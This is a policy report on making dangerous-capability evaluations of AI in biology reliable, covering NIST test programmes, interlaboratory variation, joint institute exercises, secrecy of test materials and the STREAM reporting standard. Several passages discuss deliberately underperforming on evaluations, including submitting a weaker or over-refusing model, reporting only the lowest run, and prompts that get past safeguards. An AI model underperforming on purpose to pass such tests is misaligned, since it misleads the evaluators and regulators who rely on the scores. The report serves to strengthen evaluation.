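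|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| B | 3.4% | 0% |
| C | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| D | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| E | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| F | 0.2% | 0.2% |

All six tools agreed with NIST's label on 923 of the 999 sequences, and a majority vote of the tools matched NIST's label on all 999. Most disagreements came from differing definitions. One tool passed a gene that NIST's source had listed as contributing to disease, because harmless bacteria use similar genes in ordinary metabolism. Another passed a sequence because its database was larger than NIST's and included an exact match in an unregulated organism. About half the false alarms involved a common laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has regulated relatives. One tool had been less accurate overall in an earlier version, but it caught up after its developers compared definitions with the other developers.

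These error rates apply to easy cases. NIST chose sequences it thought were unambiguous, to check a minimum level of performance. A tool that misses 0.2% of them could miss a much larger share of sequences altered to avoid detection.

Since August 2025, NIST has produced a new test set every month for companies that sell DNA. Three partner organisations, IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA, hand out the sets, score the answers and send anonymised results to NIST. Each set has 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are of concern, 200 are harmless and 600 are ungraded. The ungraded sequences hide which ones are graded and let NIST try out candidates for later sets. Before this, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the main industry consortium audited its members' screening only when they joined.

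To pass, a company must catch more than 95% of the sequences of concern, so it can miss at most nine of the 200. It must also label more than 75% of all graded sequences correctly. This second requirement is much looser, since a company that caught all 200 sequences of concern could also flag 99 of the 200 harmless sequences and still pass. Laird and colleagues chose thresholds that every tool they tested could already reach, and prioritized catching dangerous orders. As of July 2026, the median company caught 96.75% of the sequences of concern and labelled 97.88% of all graded sequences correctly.

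With only 200 sequences of concern, a company that catches 93% in the long run would still pass by luck roughly one month in ten, so a series of monthly results is much better evidence than a single pass.

NIST has also tested the companies more directly, by placing twelve orders for DNA that contained fragments of viral genomes. For nine of the orders, the company followed up with NIST before supplying anything. The other three went through without follow-up. In each case, the company might not have screened the order, or it might have judged the sequence safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The monthly test would not show how a company deals with a customer after its software flags an order, just as a test of a bare model doesn't show what the finished product will do.

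A biology benchmark could copy much of this. Evaluators could mix new, unscored questions in with the scored ones, measure how hard the new ones are, and score the good ones next time. An outside body could run the test so that neither the developer nor the question-writers mark the answers.

Laboratory advice would be much harder to label than sequences. NIST could label a sequence by applying federal guidance and a list of regulated organisms, but there is no similar rule for deciding whether three paragraphs of laboratory advice would help a beginner. The questions would also take longer to produce, because an expert may need hours to write and check one good troubleshooting question, while a computer can cut thousands of sequence fragments from public databases. Writing several hundred new questions every month is probably impractical, but replacing a tenth of them might be feasible.

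### Face-recognition tests in which NIST keeps the photos

In NIST's face-recognition tests, developers submit their software and NIST runs it on photos the developers have never seen. In the main type of test, the software compares two photos and estimates whether they show the same person. Machine Design reported that one set of tests, on software submitted in 2018, used 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people. By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the two-photo test, according to Biometric Update.

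*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains the rules, which are mostly meant to keep the test fair and the photos secret. NIST supplies no training images. It first runs the software on a few sample images to confirm that the output is exactly the same as on the developer's own computers. The software must not learn from the test photos or contact any server. If it tries to contact one, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. NIST still limits developers to one submission every four months, partly because frequent scores would let them gradually tune their software to the hidden photos.

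NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) works similarly, testing AI models on data they haven't seen. The voluntary programme began in July 2026. NIST (2026) calls its environment "sequestered", meaning that it keeps the data away from developers. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), organisations can offer either models or data to test them on, and the results will be public. The first three tasks involve interpreting images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of them is a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the programme could show whether the arrangement works for models this large.

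NIST's face-recognition testing method would have to change in several ways for a leading chatbot. A face-recognition company sends NIST a finished program, but a leading model's trained network is extremely valuable and needs a lot of specialised hardware. Evaluators therefore usually send their questions to the developer's computers, which exposes the test to the developer unless both sides agree on how to protect it. Open-weight models are the exception, because NIST can run them on its own machines.

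The initial check would also differ, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. NIST and the developer could each run 50 practice questions several times and check that their average scores agree within the expected variation, rather than looking for identical output.

Biology tests are also far smaller. A leak of 50 photos out of 30 million would have no noticeable effect on the results, but 50 leaked questions would be half of the hundred-question test. The four-month limit would help prevent tuning, but developers need to run the test before each release, and they may release several models a year.

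Perhaps the most important difference is that face-recognition companies want high scores, while an AI developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation because it could then release the model with fewer restrictions. Hiding the photos removes the easiest way to cheat on a face-recognition test, but secret questions do little to stop a developer from supplying a version of its model that refuses too often, or from allowing the model too little time to reason. NIST would also have to control the model version and settings, and work hard to get the model's best performance.

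### How far two laboratories can differ

In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser usually divides one well-mixed sample and sends a portion to each laboratory. Each laboratory measures its portion in its usual way, and the spread of the results shows how much a result depends on which laboratory measured it.

For a biology test, the sample would be a frozen model, and every laboratory would use the same hundred questions. Suppose five laboratories each run the test ten times, and their average scores are 52, 57, 60, 63 and 68. Within each laboratory, single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 6. Averaging ten runs removes most of the variation between runs, so nearly all of the spread between laboratories must come from differences in how they work.

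To find the standard deviation of a single result from a randomly chosen laboratory, the organiser adds the squares of the two figures and takes the square root:

√(2² + 6²) = √40 ≈ 6.3 points.

When two laboratories each report one result, both results vary in this way, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 × 6.3, or about 8.9 points. About 95% of such differences will be smaller than 1.96 times that, or 17.5 points. One laboratory could report 50 and another 67 for the same model purely because of how they measured it. Under the thresholds set for the hundred questions, a score of 67 would rule the capability in, while a score of 50 would only lead to a harder test.

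| What the evaluators compare | Standard deviation of each result | 95% of differences are smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs in the same laboratory | 2.0 | 5.5 points |
| Single runs in two laboratories | 6.3 | 17.5 points |
| Averages of ten runs in two laboratories | 6.0 | 16.7 points |
| Single runs in two laboratories, after they halve the differences in how they work | 3.6 | 10.0 points |

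Agreeing on prompts, time limits and marking does much more to reduce differences between laboratories' results than running the test ten times instead of once, which barely helps. A laboratory working alone can't discover this because it sees only its own results, which are consistent with each other.

The 2 points in this example may be optimistic. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated identical comparisons on one language-model benchmark, the measured difference between two setups typically varied by 14.4 percentage points from run to run. In a separate case, an apparent gain of 23.3 points became a loss of 9.3. The paper proposes reporting a difference only if it is larger than the spread between repeats.

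A comparison like this shows how far laboratories disagree, but not which of them is right. Chemists often take the average or the median as the best estimate. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that would be a mistake if the laboratory that got 68 did so because it had better prompts, since an attacker might find those prompts too. But a lenient grader, or letting the model search for the answers, could also have produced that score, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out the cause.

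The laboratories must also test exactly the same copy of the model, or they have received different samples.

### Joint tests by national AI institutes

A series of joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes comes closest to such a comparison. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results.

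On a set of school mathematics problems, the institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US measured the model's score as 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples before each question, and the US and Singapore had used the same eight. The institutes shared code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After these differences were fixed, Singapore's score was 96.2%. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a gap this large from ordinary programming choices could decide whether a model crossed a threshold.

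On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. Here the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US had spent extra time improving its own. The standard deviation of the three scores is about 4.7 points, not far from the 6 in the worked example. But the UK and US had reported margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, so a reader who saw just one result would have had no idea how much another laboratory's might differ. (Three laboratories are too few for a good estimate, and statistically the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 30.)

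A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The third and largest exercise tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models, starting with the same level of randomness, ten attempts per task and the same limit on text. Each institute then changed different settings to see the effect.

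The choice of benchmark affected success far more than the wording of the prompt or the loss of a single tool. Results varied considerably between attempts. On a benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the figure for the other model was 57%. Averaging more attempts reduced the uncertainty up to about five attempts, but little after that. The standard deviation between attempts was mostly about 2 to 5 points. UK AISI also reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the evaluators may have been partly responsible for some failures.

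The two accounts of this exercise disagree about which model did worse with more randomness. Seah and colleagues report that it made Model E worse and left Model F largely unaffected, while UK AISI's summary reverses the models. The summary is probably wrong, because the full report includes detailed results and a plausible explanation. The error is small, but a laboratory that chose its settings from the summary would make the wrong adjustment.

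These exercises are useful mainly for finding causes of disagreement. They can't show how much laboratories in general would disagree about a biology test, because none of them was about biology and only a few institutes ran the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every institute's role in all three exercises and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models. Many others translated questions, marked answers or analysed transcripts. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. The US, which helped to lead the first exercise, is not listed as a participant in the other two.

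Joint testing doesn't always show whether two institutes would reach the same result separately. In July 2026 the UK and US institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one set of results for both institutes. Sharing the work saves effort, but a comparison would require each institute to run the test without seeing the other's score.

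### Accrediting laboratories

Most people who rely on a laboratory can't inspect it, so an accreditation body inspects it for them. NIST (2010) defines accreditation as recognition that a laboratory is competent to provide valid testing or calibration services within a stated scope. NIST runs the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), whose fields include acoustical testing, asbestos analysis and biometrics testing, according to NIST's *NVLAP General Application* (2026).

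A laboratory accredited for asbestos analysis has shown that it can identify and count fibres by particular methods. An assessor can check this by giving it samples with known contents. The accreditation doesn't cover the laboratory's other work or mean that a building is safe.

A sensible scope of accreditation for biological AI evaluation might be "automated question-and-answer tests of laboratory troubleshooting, by a named method". The assessor could ask the laboratory to test a frozen model with a known score, mark a set of reference answers, and find a fault planted in the test software. The assessor could also check whether staff keep proper records and store hidden questions securely. This accreditation shouldn't cover trials with volunteers, which need different skills.

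At present an assessor would have little to check a laboratory against. NIST's *Accreditation* explains that NVLAP sets up a programme when people ask for one and demonstrate a need, and that each programme includes specific standards, methods and protocols. NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks is still a draft and leaves many choices to the evaluator. Without an agreed method and reference samples, accreditation could confirm that a laboratory was well organised but not that its scores were right. Even an established programme can be short of places for new laboratories. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced that NVLAP was pausing new applications for cryptographic and security testing in March 2026.

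Accreditation also can't make up for a test with poor construct validity. The reference materials and comparisons should probably come first, and accreditation should wait until there is a method good enough to justify it.

### Whether a capability can be calibrated

Many people doubt that these methods can work for AI. A kilogram is the same everywhere, but nobody has defined a unit of troubleshooting ability, and there is no true value that a perfect test would find. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. If so, two laboratories with different tests may be measuring different things rather than measuring the same thing badly.

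The sceptics can also argue that AI changes too quickly for these methods. A reference material for cholesterol stays useful for years, but a model may be out of date before five laboratories have finished testing it. The tests change too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence used to forecast AI progress, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale and that evaluation protocols changed. If a score rises from 50 to 60 between two versions of a benchmark, the cause could be a better model or an easier test.

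Results can be comparable without a natural unit, as the octane rating of petrol shows. A laboratory runs the fuel in a standard engine and finds the mixture of two reference fuels that starts to knock under the same conditions. If that mixture is 95% isooctane and 5% heptane, the fuel gets a rating of 95, whatever it contains. Refineries and car makers rely on this rating, even though it is defined entirely by an agreed procedure and two reference points.

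Evaluators could treat frozen models similarly. Suppose a frozen model scores 60 on this year's hundred questions and 52 on next year's. The new set is about 8 points harder for a model of that ability, and evaluators can allow for this when they compare new models with old ones. They can keep using the frozen model for this after everyone else has stopped using it. They would need several such models, because the new questions might be harder for weak models but no harder for strong ones. The procedure could include the uniform scoring that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

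The reply seems right about comparisons. Agreed procedures and controls would let a government tell whether model B did better than model A, or whether a laboratory's equipment was faulty, and both would be improvements. But the octane rating is useful because engineers know from experience how fuels with different ratings behave in engines. Nobody has comparable experience of what happens when a model that scores 60 is released to the public. Five laboratories could therefore agree that a model scores 60 and still be wrong to conclude that it would help a beginner.

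Agreement between laboratories doesn't show that their scores are accurate, because the laboratories may all share the same bias. Evaluators also need a different kind of measurement, such as an uplift trial. If even three or four models with known scores went through such trials, evaluators could start to learn what a score of 40 or 60 means in practice.

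## Protecting test questions, model answers and results

Five laboratories can compare their scores on the hundred troubleshooting questions only if they all have the questions. For most standards, test materials are easy to share. For example, anyone can look up how to measure the octane rating of petrol, buy the reference fuels and repeat a refinery's measurement. Mistakes are found because so many people can check.

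Publishing the details of a dangerous-capability evaluation can ruin it or do harm. Questions may leak into training data, answers may help an attacker, and scores may show a malicious user which model to choose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, also warns of attention hazards, where publicity points people towards a danger they might have overlooked.

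If the hundred questions about harmless bacteria leak, the evaluators can replace them with a new test. A leaked set of correct answers about a dangerous pathogen does more lasting damage, because the answers stay dangerous however many new tests the evaluators write. Evaluators have to guard against both attackers who want the answers and honest AI companies that may collect them by accident with the rest of their training data.

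Most biological knowledge could conceivably help someone do harm, so secrecy has to be selective. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, singles out information that someone could turn into a serious threat with little or no modification. It cites al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which drew on scientific journal articles. Because the programme never succeeded, the case shows that attackers read the literature, but not that reading it is enough to carry out an attack.

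### What to publish, what to lock away and what to destroy

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft on misuse suggests that developers could publish their general method for building threat scenarios, the broad categories of attacker they consider and how they chose their experts. It advises more caution with detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly identified routes to harm and information about specific pathogens, some of which may be suitable only for a limited group. These lists cover risk assessments, not test results, but evaluators can use similar reasoning to decide which test materials and results to publish.

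Suppose the model scores 75 on the hundred questions. The evaluators then switch off its safeguards and give it 40 harder questions that are closer to dangerous work. They also ask laboratory staff to try some of its advice on harmless bacteria. A sensible set of rules might look like this:

| Product | Who should see it | Storage | When to destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Everyone, except for techniques that get past safeguards | Public website, with dated versions | Never |
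| Total score | Everyone, once the developer has fixed any serious weakness in its safeguards | Public report | Never |
| Scores by topic | The developer's safety staff, government evaluators and an independent checker | Encrypted, with a record of who opens the file | Never, but review each year for release |
| Questions and answer key | People who write, run or check the test | Isolated system, with the key kept apart from the questions | Publish harmless questions when they retire; destroy dangerous ones after the last check that needs them |
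| Model transcripts | Named graders and the independent checker | Isolated system; two people must approve any copy | Delete dangerous passages after a fixed period, perhaps two years; keep the marks |
| Laboratory findings | The laboratory, the developer and government evaluators; a summary for everyone else | Ordinary laboratory records, unless they reveal a new route to harm | Keep for as long as anyone relies on the result |

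Readers need the method to judge the result, and an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that three experts marked each answer.

The arguments for and against publishing the total score are more evenly balanced. Once a model is on the market, an attacker can find out a good deal by asking it questions, so hiding the total offers limited protection. Governments and companies that screen DNA orders also need warning that models are improving. The main reason to delay publication is to let the developer fix a weakness first.

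Scores by topic reveal more than an overall score. An overall score of 60 might be the average of 35, 55 and 90 on three topics, and an attacker who sees the 90 knows which part of a project to trust the model with. The people responsible for safeguards need the same number to decide which topic to cover first, so they should have it even if the public doesn't.

A question can be sensitive even without its answer, because it may show which step experts consider difficult. Ackerman and colleagues restricted their list of tasks to vetted users for a similar reason. Developers can still show readers what the questions are like. McCaslin and colleagues accept a redacted example if it still shows how complex the task is. Their invented example hides the organism and the technique, but shows the length of the answer and how the question ranks for difficulty.

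The transcripts are probably the most sensitive product of an evaluation. A transcript may show a strong model answering all 40 questions correctly and explaining each answer in words a beginner could follow. It may also contain prompts that get past the model's safeguards. Deleting transcripts immediately would be safest, but evaluators need them to find marking errors, and CAISI discovered some cheating only when it searched old logs with a new tool. Evaluators who delete their transcripts after a month can't go back and search them this way.

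Laboratory work can test whether a model's plausible answer works. Staff can publish the finding that a model can fix a routine fault, but they should restrict any shortcut they happen to find that would also work with a dangerous organism. They should keep the raw records, because without them nobody could investigate an accident or a disputed result.

Evaluators can't sort everything in advance, because they don't know what the model will write. Atanda and colleagues propose a procedure for biosecurity research that allows for this. The research team assesses its project before approval, again within eight weeks of starting, and once more at the end. It rates likelihood and impact on five-point scales, and the ratings place the work in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. Higher-risk projects may continue, but the team has to withhold some methods or data, and in rare cases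 the work stops. The first form takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour, so the procedure would add little work to an evaluation. An independent group reviews the judgements, since researchers may be too generous about their own work.

During the test, evaluators should isolate the test environment and give an AI agent only the access its task requires, as NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises.

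### Restricted question sets and access through a third party

The simplest arrangement is a restricted benchmark, where one organisation keeps the questions and either runs the test itself or lends them to laboratories it trusts. This costs little beyond secure storage and paperwork, but every new holder adds a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the questions in any year, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% a year. With twenty, it is about 33% a year and about 70% over three years. A secret test lent to many laboratories to compare their results would therefore become unusable quite quickly.

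Restricted benchmarks also make it difficult to check for contamination. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to avoid overlap between training data and test questions, and to measure any that remains. Doing either would require the developer to see the questions or the evaluators to see the training data, and each side has good reasons not to share.

A third party can decide who gets access, so that the owner does not have to judge every request. IBBIS, the biosecurity organisation that helps to distribute NIST's tests of DNA screening, does this for the data and software behind a 2025 paper in *Science* on AI-designed proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains the rules. Researchers give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive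 software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, including a promise not to pass it on.

IBBIS can also release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to protect the material for as long as necessary. A similar system for tests would need permanent funding too, and experts with time to read applications.

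*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers for the tools themselves, with rules on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify it. NTI, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, argues that managed access gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Managed access to a test would give its provider the same basis for oversight. If IBBIS or a similar body gave each laboratory a slightly different set of questions and recorded who received which, it could trace a leak to its source.

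But a committee like this only checks whether an applicant is a legitimate scientist. A researcher at a leading AI company would easily pass, and could still spoil the test by letting the questions into the company's training data. The agreement would have to explicitly forbid training on the questions, and somebody would have to check that the company complied. The IBBIS rules are therefore a better model for sharing transcripts and laboratory findings with scientists than for handling questions that are still in use.

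### Classified information and controlled information

A government can protect the most dangerous material by classifying it. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and anyone who leaks it can go to prison. Classification is the strongest legal protection, and it suits threat scenarios that draw on intelligence about real attackers.

Classification also shuts out most of the people who could find mistakes. Few academic virologists have a clearance, and many engineers at AI companies are foreign citizens. Allied institutes could share classified questions only under special arrangements, so a comparison between several countries would be slow to set up. The US government generally can't classify a company's own questions merely because they are dangerous, since it must own or control the information or have had it produced. Tests that government evaluators write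 themselves could easily meet that condition. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the centre would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release.

Controlled unclassified information is a category below classified information. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) defines it as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect. NIST's SP 800-171 sets basic security requirements for outside organisations that hold it, and SP 800-172 sets stricter ones for material connected with critical programmes or especially valuable assets. The 2025 document is a draft of the latest revision of SP 800-172. NIST published the final version on 13 May 2026, with a companion guide for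 assessors, and expanded the requirements on access control, dividing up networks, keeping track of equipment and securing the supply chain.

The stricter requirements assume an opponent with skill, money and patience, such as a hostile state, who will sometimes get in. They therefore aim to keep intruders out, limit what they can do once inside, and help the organisation recover. The draft includes several measures that would suit the 40 harder questions:

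- Two people must approve sensitive actions. For the test, this could include exporting the answer key or giving somebody new access.
- The organisation keeps sensitive files only in an isolated part of its network. It can then apply the strict rules to a few machines and avoid the cost of upgrading every computer it owns.
- Decoys attract intruders. A false file labelled as the answer key would be useful, because nobody honest has a reason to open it.
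- Staff periodically return systems to a known clean state, which removes an intruder who has been hiding there.

Ross and Pillitteri leave blanks in some of their requirements. The requirement for two-person approval, for instance, lets the agency or the organisation decide which actions it covers. One laboratory could require a second person's approval for every copy of a transcript and another only for changes to passwords, and both would comply. A standard for evaluations would have to fill in these blanks the same way for everyone.

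According to the final version (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), these rules bind an outside laboratory only if a federal agency selects them and includes them in a contract or another agreement, and NIST doesn't expect agencies to select all of them. A company that writes 40 dangerous questions for its own use, with no government contract, probably has no duty to follow any of the rules, though it may do so voluntarily. If NIST's centre lent its own questions to the company, and these qualified as controlled information, the agreement could require SP 800-172 from the start.

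Hanke and colleagues asked NIST to require proper cybersecurity for withheld information. They warn that a platform for sharing it would concentrate sensitive material in one place, where hostile states might try to steal it. SP 800-172 is an obvious candidate for that requirement, though it would be expensive for a small university group. It covers only how to protect the files, not whom to trust with them or whether the questions are any good.

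### Hiding the test from the developer and the model from the tester

When evaluators run a test on the developer's computers, they have to trust the developer not to keep the questions. Some kinds of computation could reduce the need for that trust.

One approach uses a sealed area inside a computer chip. The evaluators send in their questions and the developer sends in its model, both encrypted. The sealed area runs only a program that both sides have inspected, and it releases only the score. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break in.

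Another approach is to split secret numbers between computers. Suppose the evaluators' secret number is 7. They split it into two pieces, 52 and −45, and send one to each of two computers that don't share their pieces. To multiply the secret number by 3, each computer multiplies its own piece, which gives 156 and −135. The evaluators add these together and get 21, although neither computer ever had the 7. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which one piece alone reveals nothing about the secret.) Both computers have the 3 in this example. If it were one of the numbers that make up a developer's model, the developer would want it hidden too, which would require extra steps and messages between the computers. A leading model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so a test run this way would be much slower and more expensive than an ordinary one.

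CAISI has agreed to study, with OpenMined, ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing across organisations without exposing their data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement on 27 March. (A CRADA is a research agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner.) The two plan to use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, and the findings will inform voluntary standards.

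The announcement lists national security among the reasons for confidentiality, but its examples of what to measure are effects on work and productivity, and it doesn't mention biology. It also gives no technique, cost or timetable. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's news showed no later announcement about the project. The agreement shows that NIST takes the problem seriously, but evaluators can't yet use it to plan a biology test.

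Even if a system of this kind worked perfectly, releasing only the score would prevent anyone from reading the transcripts to find cheating or faults in the setup. An approved reviewer could perhaps read a random sample inside the protected system. The developer might also submit a weaker model than the one it plans to sell. To prevent this, the program could compute a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and the evaluators could compare it with the fingerprint of the released version.

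Hidden computation may prove useful sooner for checking whether the evaluators' questions appear in the developer's training data, because searching text takes far less computing than running a leading model. A program could compare the two and report only the number of matches, so neither side would have to show the other its files. The program would catch direct copies but miss thoroughly reworded questions.

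### What an attestor would need to see

STREAM lets developers leave sensitive details out of a report without losing credit if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement, called an attestation. McCaslin and colleagues suggest attestations for ways of getting past safeguards and for evidence about elicitation that is too sensitive to publish. Developers may also use them for anything else they reasonably believe the public is better off not knowing.

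An attestation is only as strong as the work behind it. "We have received the 40 questions" would tell readers almost nothing. "Two virologists answered a random sample of the questions independently and disagreed with the key on one of them" would tell them a lot. To support the main claims in a report on the 40 questions, an attestor would need roughly the following:

| Claim in the public report | What the attestor needs |
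|---|---|
| The questions test a skill that an attacker would need | All the questions and the full threat model |
| The answer key is correct | The key, a record of disagreements between its writers, and experts of the attestor's own |
| The model scored 60% | Every transcript, so that the attestor can choose which to re-mark |
| The evaluators got the model's best performance | The prompts, tools, spending limits and hours of work |
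| The evaluators set the threshold before the test | A dated copy that the attestor received before testing began |
| The developer tested the model it released | Access to both versions, or matching fingerprints |
| The developer reported all the relevant results | A log of every run, including abandoned ones |

The attestor has to choose the sample. Suppose the attestor re-marks 50 of 1,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. The attestor can then be 95% confident that the graders mismarked fewer than about 6% of the 1,000. If the developer had picked the 50, the same result would be very weak evidence.

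The log of runs is easy to forget. McCaslin and colleagues note that, in tests of general ability, companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model against a benchmark and tuned them to it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a company might instead be tempted to make its model look less capable by running the test five times and reporting only the lowest score. That score would be accurate, but readers could learn of the other four runs only from the log.

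Attestation takes time that developers may not want to give. McCaslin and colleagues note that before some past releases, people had only a few hours or days to consider test results. An attestor who starts after them would have even less time, unless the developer shares the questions and thresholds well before the test. The attestor also needs secure storage and is one more party that could leak the material. Outsiders still can't check the evidence, so they have to rely on the attestor's competence and independence.

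### Comparing tests without exchanging secrets

Evaluators in different countries find it even harder to check each other's work. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a plan from August 2026, describes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI runs it with Concordia AI, and SecureBio gives technical advice. Members join by invitation, and NTI doesn't publish their names. They may repeat what they hear at meetings, but not who said it.

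The group plans to work out what has to match before two results are comparable, how tested capabilities relate to known threats, whether published tests are valid and reliable, and what further evidence a decision would need. It expects to begin with a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a shared reporting template. It also plans an exercise in which all participants decide what to do about the same real or hypothetical finding. If one would release the model and another wouldn't, the group will try to establish whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different threats or had different thresholds. The exercise could be very useful because it doesn't require participants to share secrets, and there is little evidence on how consistently organisations make these decisions.

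Participants may discuss only lawfully published information, and only at a general level. They may not share exact prompts, unpublished questions or results, private model settings, ways around safeguards, or advice on biological procedures. Removing names from restricted material doesn't make it acceptable to share. The group also won't test or certify models.

The rule greatly limits what the group can compare. Suppose laboratory A reports that a model scored 50 on its private questions, and laboratory B reports that the same model scored 67 on its own private set. If A's report omits the model's reasoning effort setting, the group can point out the omission but can't ask A for the setting. It also can't give both sets of questions to the same experts to find out which is harder, or read the transcripts to see whether B's grader was too lenient. When the published evidence is too limited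 for a comparison, NTI says the group will say so and identify the study that would settle the matter. The laboratories would have to run that study themselves, outside the group.

A looser rule would allow better comparisons, but it might well prevent the group from meeting, because Chinese and American evaluators would have legal and security reasons to avoid meetings where people exchanged private test material. The stricter rule also gives laboratories a mild incentive to publish more, since the group can use a setting as soon as its owner has lawfully made it public.

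### What secrecy prevents and what it hides

The strongest argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back dangerous information. Before publishing the *Science* paper, the researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft reports that some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. The researchers followed the cybersecurity practice of keeping a flaw quiet until a repair is available, and helped to distribute improvements to DNA screening before they published.

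Evaluators who find that a model's filters are easy to get past could likewise tell the developer, wait for a repair and then publish the result. This works less well when no repair is possible. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so evaluators might have to restrict some findings about it for years.

On the other side, McCaslin and colleagues recall that when outsiders couldn't see the evidence, Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Unlike those companies, an AI developer could claim that openness would help terrorists, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell a sincere concern from an excuse.

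Honest mistakes are probably a more common problem than fraud. On several public biology benchmarks, models' scores levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions or answers. Researchers could notice this because many had access to the tests. The owner of a secret test might see the same pattern and conclude that the models had reached their limit.

Such an error can make a model look safe. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of the hundred troubleshooting questions, and the model would truly get 70% right. It loses a mark for each of those 20 it answers correctly, so it scores about 56. That is below the threshold of 60 for ruling the capability in, so the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the model had fallen short.

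The value of secrecy therefore depends on the material. Keeping the hundred harmless questions secret protects only the test, so the evaluators can publish each question when they stop using it and let anyone look for mistakes. They can't publish the 40 dangerous ones, but they can pay outside experts to check the answer key under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. If the owner of a secret test has never published an error rate, a low score on it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

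## Reporting results so that outsiders can judge them

A developer may have sound questions, a checked answer key and careful testers, and still publish a result that outsiders can't judge. If it reports only that "the model scored below experts on a virology test", readers can't tell whether the result came from months of careful work or one afternoon with a ten-question quiz.

Developers usually publish such claims in a system card (also called a model card or model report), which accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists what a system card should include about each benchmark test of chemical or biological capability.

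The project started from a checklist that one team member had written for analysing such reports. Three researchers separately extended it to cover faults they had noticed in recent system cards, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to grade two recent system cards, to test whether their grades would agree, and the team then clarified the wording.

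### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and the capability, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
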